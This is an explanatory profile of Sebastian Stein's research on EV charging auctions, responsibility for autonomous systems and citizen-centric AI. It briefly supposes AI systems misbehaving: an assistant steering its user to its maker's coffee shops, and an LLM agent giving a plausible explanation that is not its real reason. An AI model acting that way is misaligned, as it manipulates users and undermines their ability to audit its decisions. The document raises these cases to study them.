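With an empty battery and only one day to consider, 3 kWh is worth nothing, 4 kWh is worth $2.50 and 5 kWh is worth $20. With 7 kWh, the driver could visit the customer or, if there was no emergency, go to both work and the gym, so 7 kWh is worth 0.05 × $200 + 0.95 × $22.50 = $31.375. Few people would work this out before plugging in. The example also violates the assumption behind the 2011 auction, because the fifth unit is worth far more than the four before it.

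The researchers built a game called Bid2Charge to find out what people actually do. The player drives an electric delivery van, bids for electricity each day and then chooses which deliveries to make. The game had three bidding interfaces. The full one let players enter a value for every amount of electricity. A simpler one took a single price per kWh and a maximum amount, and the simplest offered three fixed prices, such as $1, $2 and $4 per kWh.

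*Market Interfaces for Electric Vehicle Charging* (Stein, Gerding and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers assigned each worker one interface and paid a bonus for good results. In the first experiment, 130 people played for 30 simulated days. Those with the full interface made an average profit of $66.96 in the game, compared with $91.38 for those with the single price and $91.93 for those with the three options. They also spent a total of 689 seconds on their bids, compared with 502 for those with the three options.

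In the second experiment, 189 people played a ten-day game three times. In the first game, players with the single-price interface earned 70% more than those with the full interface ($26.80 against $15.60). Players with the full interface improved with practice, but they never overtook the others and took about twice as long over their bids as players with three options. In a survey afterwards, they were more likely to call the auction unnecessarily complex.

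The objection largely holds for detailed bids, but simple bids seem to solve much of the problem. A perfectly rational player would have lost little by using the single price instead of the full interface, while real players gained a lot. In the first experiment, players with the single price also bought 20% less electricity than those with three options, for the same profit. Stein and colleagues suggest that being asked for a maximum may have made them more careful, but this finding is less secure because the difference did not recur in the second experiment.

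The researchers also tested a program that learned the game by trial and error. Both the program and the human players did better when the researchers lowered the top option from $4 to $3 per kWh. A designer could therefore use such a program to compare interfaces before paying for a trial with people.

The experiments provide less evidence on whether people would try to cheat. The game drew its electricity prices at random, so players had no human rivals to outwit. Players could earn a bonus of at most $3, and nearly nine in ten had never driven an electric or hybrid car. A driver who risks missing work might bid more cautiously. Stein and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and planned trials with real vehicles. Their first conference paper on Bid2Charge won the Best Innovative Applications Award at AAMAS in 2016.

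### Beyond the shared transformer

Charging is still a large part of Stein's work in 2026. EVtonomy, a route planner for electric vehicles, is now a spin-out company. An off-grid station like FEVER's is limited by how much electricity it can generate and store, rather than by the capacity of a street's transformer.

Storage changes the incentive problem because the 2011 and 2012 mechanisms treat electricity as lost unless a car takes it immediately, whereas a station with batteries can save it for tomorrow's drivers. Refusing someone a charge today therefore wastes less electricity, but the station has to weigh each car against others that may not arrive for days. Commitments also become riskier. The 2012 mechanism relied only on predictions about cars, but an off-grid station that promises a driver a full battery by morning also relies on predictions about the weather.

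## Citizen-centric AI and the work with Sarvapali Ramchurn

Even with a truthful charging mechanism, drivers have to reveal when they leave home and how badly they need the car. They may want to know who else sees that information, or why a neighbour got more power. Since about 2020, Stein has worked on these questions under the heading of citizen-centric AI.

One of Stein's main collaborators is Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton. Ramchurn is part of Responsible AI UK, a national research network that has helped fund some of the later work described below.

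### Partnerships between people and machines

In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships* (2021), Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings argue that people and AI systems will increasingly work side by side and change each other's behaviour, so testing the software alone is not enough. They call a partnership trustworthy if its humans and machines can rely on each other, organise themselves to suit their strengths and answer for what they do.

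One danger is a feedback loop. For example, a CCTV operator might correct a program that flags possible intruders. If the operator tends to suspect people of a certain age or skin colour, the program learns to flag more of them, which strengthens the operator's prejudice. The program cannot easily avoid this, because it treats the operator's corrections as the truth. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest independent reviews of users, and programs designed to challenge users' corrections, but they concede that reviews are slow and expensive.

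People may also mislead a system on purpose. When volunteers gathered reports online after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, some people lied about conditions in their settlement to attract aid. A driver who claims an early start creates the same problem, and the paper proposes mechanism design to address it. But according to the paper, the usual theory assumes people are rational, when they often settle for the first option that seems good enough.

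In earlier disaster-response research by Ramchurn and others, a planning program let team members choose their preferred tasks. This sometimes led to poor choices for the team, because the program did not account for people's constraints and often could not warn them of the consequences. Teams did better with a person mediating between them and the program than they did using the program directly or working without it.

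Stein wrote the paper's two illustrative stories. In one, David and Tom arrive in an Italian earthquake zone with 1,000 small drones. David sends Tom to check a supermarket, and Tom asks the drones to scout for him. A third of the drones in the area then disappear. David blames a fire, but Tom finds the site clear and denies that the loss was his fault. David had not approved the scouting, Tom did not know how the drones would carry it out, and the drones chose their own route. A complete record of data and decisions would help settle who was at fault, but in a large system it quickly becomes too big to analyse.

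### Who is responsible for a failure

In *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2021), Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues proposed making such questions precise enough for software to reason about. Vahid Yazdanpanah is a lecturer at Southampton, and Stein is one of the six authors. The paper appeared in the Blue Sky Ideas track of AAMAS 2021, which is for long-term visions, so it sets out an agenda and has no experiments. It received one of two special mentions, according to AAMAS's *Blue Sky Ideas Award*. Ramchurn was not an author, but he co-wrote a sister paper presented that February, *Responsibility ascription in trustworthy autonomous systems* (2021).

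Responsibility can concern the future or the past. If only one of three programs can correct a faulty record, that program is fully responsible for correcting it, and no other program can do so if it fails. Giving a second program the same ability makes the system more resilient, much as hiring a second provider did in Stein's thesis.

Blame for past events is harder to assign. Divband Soorati and colleagues describe two definitions of responsibility from philosophy that the Southampton group has expressed in formal logic. An agent is responsible under the first if it could have prevented the outcome, and under the second if its action guaranteed the outcome.

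Suppose a traveller is crossing a desert with one canteen of water. One companion poisons the water, another then empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. Neither companion could have saved the traveller by leaving the canteen alone, so neither is individually responsible under the first definition. Both are responsible under the second, because either act alone is enough to kill the traveller. Yazdanpanah and colleagues call this a responsibility void, in which the group is clearly responsible but each member's share is unclear.

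They want to fill such voids with degrees of responsibility. One measure they suggest building on, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's own choice decided the outcome. If the second companion had left the canteen alone, the first one's choice would have decided whether the traveller lived, so *k* is 1 and the first companion's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same reasoning gives the second companion 1/2. Both values assume a model that includes only whether the traveller died. If the model also includes the cause of death, the second companion alone caused the death from thirst.

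Other methods adapt rules for sharing costs fairly within a group. These can require a calculation for every possible subgroup, and 20 agents can form more than a million subgroups.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues also argue that courts cannot treat the owner of a driverless car as the only one who acted, since the owner gives it no direct instructions. They think any agent with some autonomy should take some of the blame. Prison would have no effect on software, so they suggest sanctions that change its behaviour, such as reducing the reward that a learning program receives. This might make driverless cars safer, but it would not compensate anyone already hit by one. A program has no money, so if a court gave it 30% of the blame, the maker, owner or insurer would have to pay its share.

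### Four requirements

The fellowship's programme covers the whole life of a system, including long periods of normal operation. *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems* (Stein and Yazdanpanah, 2023), another Blue Sky paper, sets out the programme. It defines a "citizen" as anyone who uses an AI system or is directly affected by it, whatever their nationality.

Suppose Grace lives in a block of flats with shared heating and owns an electric car. A personal agent, a program on a device in her home, learns when she comes home, how warm she likes her flat and where she drives. The agent deals with the heating operator's and the charging company's AI systems for her. It sends the charging company a request for 20 kWh by 8am, but not her destination.

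Stein and Yazdanpanah want such a system to be citizen-aware, meaning it knows people's preferences, needs and constraints while respecting their privacy. The agent could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer Grace's preferences from her actions, and ask her about the rest. Ramchurn and colleagues had suggested that an agent should ask only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of answering.

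For example, Grace's agent could delay the heating in her flat by an hour. There is an 80% chance that she will not mind and will save £1, and a 20% chance that she will be cold and £3 worse off overall. Delaying without asking gains her 0.8 × £1 − 0.2 × £3 = 20p on average. If the agent asks first, it delays the heating only when she does not mind, which gains her 0.8 × £1 = 80p on average. Asking therefore gains her 60p more, so the agent should ask unless she would give up more than 60p to avoid answering.

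A new agent has little data about its user's preferences. Stein and Yazdanpanah propose independent organisations called preference aggregators, which would pool anonymised data so that the agent could start from what similar people want. Two existing techniques could help protect privacy: federated learning, which trains a shared model while the raw data stay on people's own devices, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal little about any one person.

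A citizen-beneficial system should serve the people who use it and society as a whole. If six of Grace's neighbours want the shared hallway at 22°C and four want it at 18°C, a majority vote would set it to 22°C, with no concession to the other four. Stein and Yazdanpanah would take all ten into account when setting the temperature, using methods from computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. They would also offer incentives, such as cheaper charging when wind power is plentiful. Some people respond better to recognition than to money, so the incentives should vary.

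The system should also be citizen-sensitive, meaning fair and inclusive. Stein and Yazdanpanah propose working out numerical measures of fairness with the people affected, separately for each use. They suggest that people may accept taxi prices that rise with demand but expect fixed prices in healthcare. CCAIS notes that most research on fairness in AI deals with one-off decisions, while its own work considers long sequences of them. A rule that makes Grace wait for power one evening may be reasonable, but the same rule could make her wait every evening because she always comes home last.

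Finally, the system should be citizen-auditable. If Grace finds her car half charged, she needs to know that the program was waiting for cheap wind power and expected her to make only a short trip. A list of the program's inputs would not help her much. She should then be able to tell it to keep more charge in reserve. The law would set limits on the system's behaviour, and users would adjust it within those limits.

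Most of these techniques already existed in 2023, and the paper does not test them together. Stein and Yazdanpanah list as open problems how to learn preferences from little data, exchange them safely and price services fairly. They discussed the idea at a workshop in September 2022 with people from 15 companies, universities and government bodies, and separately with members of the public. Koohy (2023), in *C-MAS Workshop*, reports that over 50 academics attended the first workshop on the subject in May 2023.

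### Where the requirements conflict

Stein's other story in the 2021 paper shows how privacy can interfere with personalised service. Sarah's digital assistant, Alice, arranges a coffee with George's assistant, Bob. George restricts what Bob may share, so Bob reveals only when George is free. Past meetings show that George likes to meet downtown, so Alice suggests coffee shops there, listing first those belonging to the company that runs Alice. Bob accepts the first one. George dislikes that company, so he has to phone Sarah and change the plan.

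Bob could learn George's preferences by watching him, ask him to confirm every booking, or have him enter his preferences directly. Learning leads to mistakes, and the other two options can annoy people until they give up on the assistant. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that depends on how well the user understands the assistant, how much harm a wrong choice would do and how useful a fast decision is. Their approach seems sensible for a coffee, where fixing a mistake takes a phone call. It gives less guidance for medical data, where both a wrong decision and a leak could do serious harm.

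Local storage does not solve the whole problem either, because Alice could keep all of Sarah's data at home and still steer her towards its company's shops. Stein and Yazdanpanah say that a personal agent should act mainly for its owner, but somebody has to pay for the agent, and a company that gives it away will probably want something in return.

Privacy can also conflict with auditing. The full explanation for Grace's half-charged car might be that a neighbour needed power for a hospital visit, which Grace has no right to know. An auditor checking whether a system discriminates usually needs the personal details that local storage is meant to protect. The team's later evidence to Parliament suggests a partial answer: citizens' representatives audit a system, and non-profit trusts speak for communities during its development. People would then have to trust these bodies instead of checking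 the system themselves.

Incentives bring benefit and fairness into conflict. A £5 discount for turning down the heating matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, so poor households may end up cold more often. Varying the incentives between households could reduce this effect, but the system would need to know more about each household's finances. The 2023 paper does not rank the four requirements, so designers would have to settle such conflicts case by case.

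### Public positions

When he won the fellowship in 2020, Stein told the University of Southampton that "citizens must be viewed as first-class agents at the centre of AI systems". He was concerned that large systems may need private information and may give people an incentive to misstate their needs. He also said that these systems must make decisions that fit society's values and do not discriminate.

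In May 2024 Stein, Yazdanpanah and Sarah Kiden, a research fellow in the team who works on AI governance, sent evidence to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee for its inquiry into the use of AI in government. CCAIS's *Written evidence submitted by The Citizen-Centric AI Systems Team* turns the four requirements into principles for public bodies, under the name Responsible Use of Citizen-Centric AI (RECA). It asks the government to:

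- write the principles into its policies and procurement, and require impact assessments for AI projects funded through UK Research and Innovation
- create rules for auditing government AI, with routes to legal remedy for people whom it harms
- develop technical standards and certification with professional bodies
- train officials, including those who buy AI systems
- involve citizens in designing the systems and give them simple ways to complain.

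The submission also calls for checks before a system is used and monitoring afterwards. These requests are reasonable, and the one about procurement is probably the most practical, because a department can refuse to buy a system it cannot audit. But the submission does not estimate costs, prioritise the measures, or give an example of a department that has tried the framework.

It is unclear whether the committee took up any of this. The team's news page, CCAIS's *Latest News*, does not mention a response, but it records that Kiden was invited to present to Parliament in February 2026. Stein says in his election statement that he frequently advises policymakers, including the UK Parliament and the United Nations.

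At a panel in January 2025, Stein argued that AI could help design incentives for greener behaviour, according to CCAIS's *Citizen-Centric Artificial Intelligence Systems Workshop 2025* (2025). He added that this may need only small, traditional machine-learning models, which use far less energy than the largest ones. Responding to the general optimism, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind warned that people often use a process more once it becomes efficient, so total consumption can rise. This warning applies less to incentives that pay people to use less energy than to those that make energy use cheaper.

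### Workshops and prototypes

Kiden and Stein lead AI Otherwise, the team's project to find out what people want from personal agents. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops from 2024 and 2025. The first two had eight and six participants, including students, priests, journalists and retired people. They completed stories about waking up to find that an AI agent had done something extraordinary or awful, and built models of agents from Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper. They then described how their agents might help or harm a community.

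This produced 14 models. In the third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, charities and research placed some of the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and discussed what it would take to build them. The workshop appears to have been part of the January 2025 event, where CCAIS reports that many of the obstacles were not technical. People worried more about the infrastructure around flying agents than about the agents themselves. They asked who would decide what counts as a fact for fact-checking agents. They also asked who would be at fault if someone's agent hurt another person, the question Yazdanpanah and colleagues had raised in 2021.

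Schneiders and colleagues draw three lessons about the process: it is hard to recruit a varied group and keep its members involved, experts and the public use words such as "agent" differently, and a Play-Doh model is far from a working system. Each workshop had new participants, so the people who built the models did not hear the experts' views on them. The researchers also admit that their opening talks on AI may have influenced what people imagined. Only 14 people took part in the first two workshops, so the results are useful as a source of ideas but do not measure what the public wants.

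A second project aims to learn people's ethical preferences, which they may find hard to put into words. For *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*, Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a game in which the player flies a firefighting drone over a city. The player may have to choose between a burning building with many people inside and one with few, decide whether to risk the drone in a building full of fireworks, or decide whether to enter a restricted area such as an airport to save someone. The game uses these choices to estimate how far the player follows utilitarianism (maximising total benefit), virtue ethics (here, bravery) and deontology (following rules and duties).

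The game won the Best Demonstration Award at AAMAS 2025 (CCAIS, *Best Demo Award at AAMAS 2025*, 2025). The paper reports no tests with players, but Deshmukh and colleagues planned to validate the game with real users and compare it with questionnaires. Players can also make the same choice for different reasons. The game would count sending the drone into the fireworks store as bravery, but a utilitarian would also send it, because a life is worth more than a drone. The researchers also say that ethical preferences vary with the situation, so a player's choices in a fire may be a poor guide to how Grace's agent should run her heating.

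The team has also turned to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Li, Stein and Yazdanpanah (2025) argue in *Towards Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models* that these models could be central to citizen-centric systems, because people could talk to them in ordinary language and give feedback as they go. Grace could tell her agent that she has a cold and wants the flat warmer this week, without changing a schedule. The paper proposes a framework for such systems and does not report an experiment.

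Language models could make the first requirement much easier to meet, since Grace's agent may learn more from one sentence she says than from weeks of watching her thermostat. Auditing is less straightforward. At the January 2025 event, Leibo pointed out that people can read the messages such agents send each other, but the process that produces each message is still a black box. An agent could therefore give Grace a clear and friendly explanation that was not the real reason for its decision.

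Privacy depends on where the model runs. If Grace's agent relies on a model in a company's data centre, her requests leave her home. CCAIS describes the team's CAIR project as a local smart-home assistant that takes account of preferences and handles loosely worded requests. Running locally avoids the privacy problem, and the project comes closest to the personal agent in the 2023 paper. A long trial in real homes could show whether a local model learns enough about a household to be useful, and whether people check what it does.
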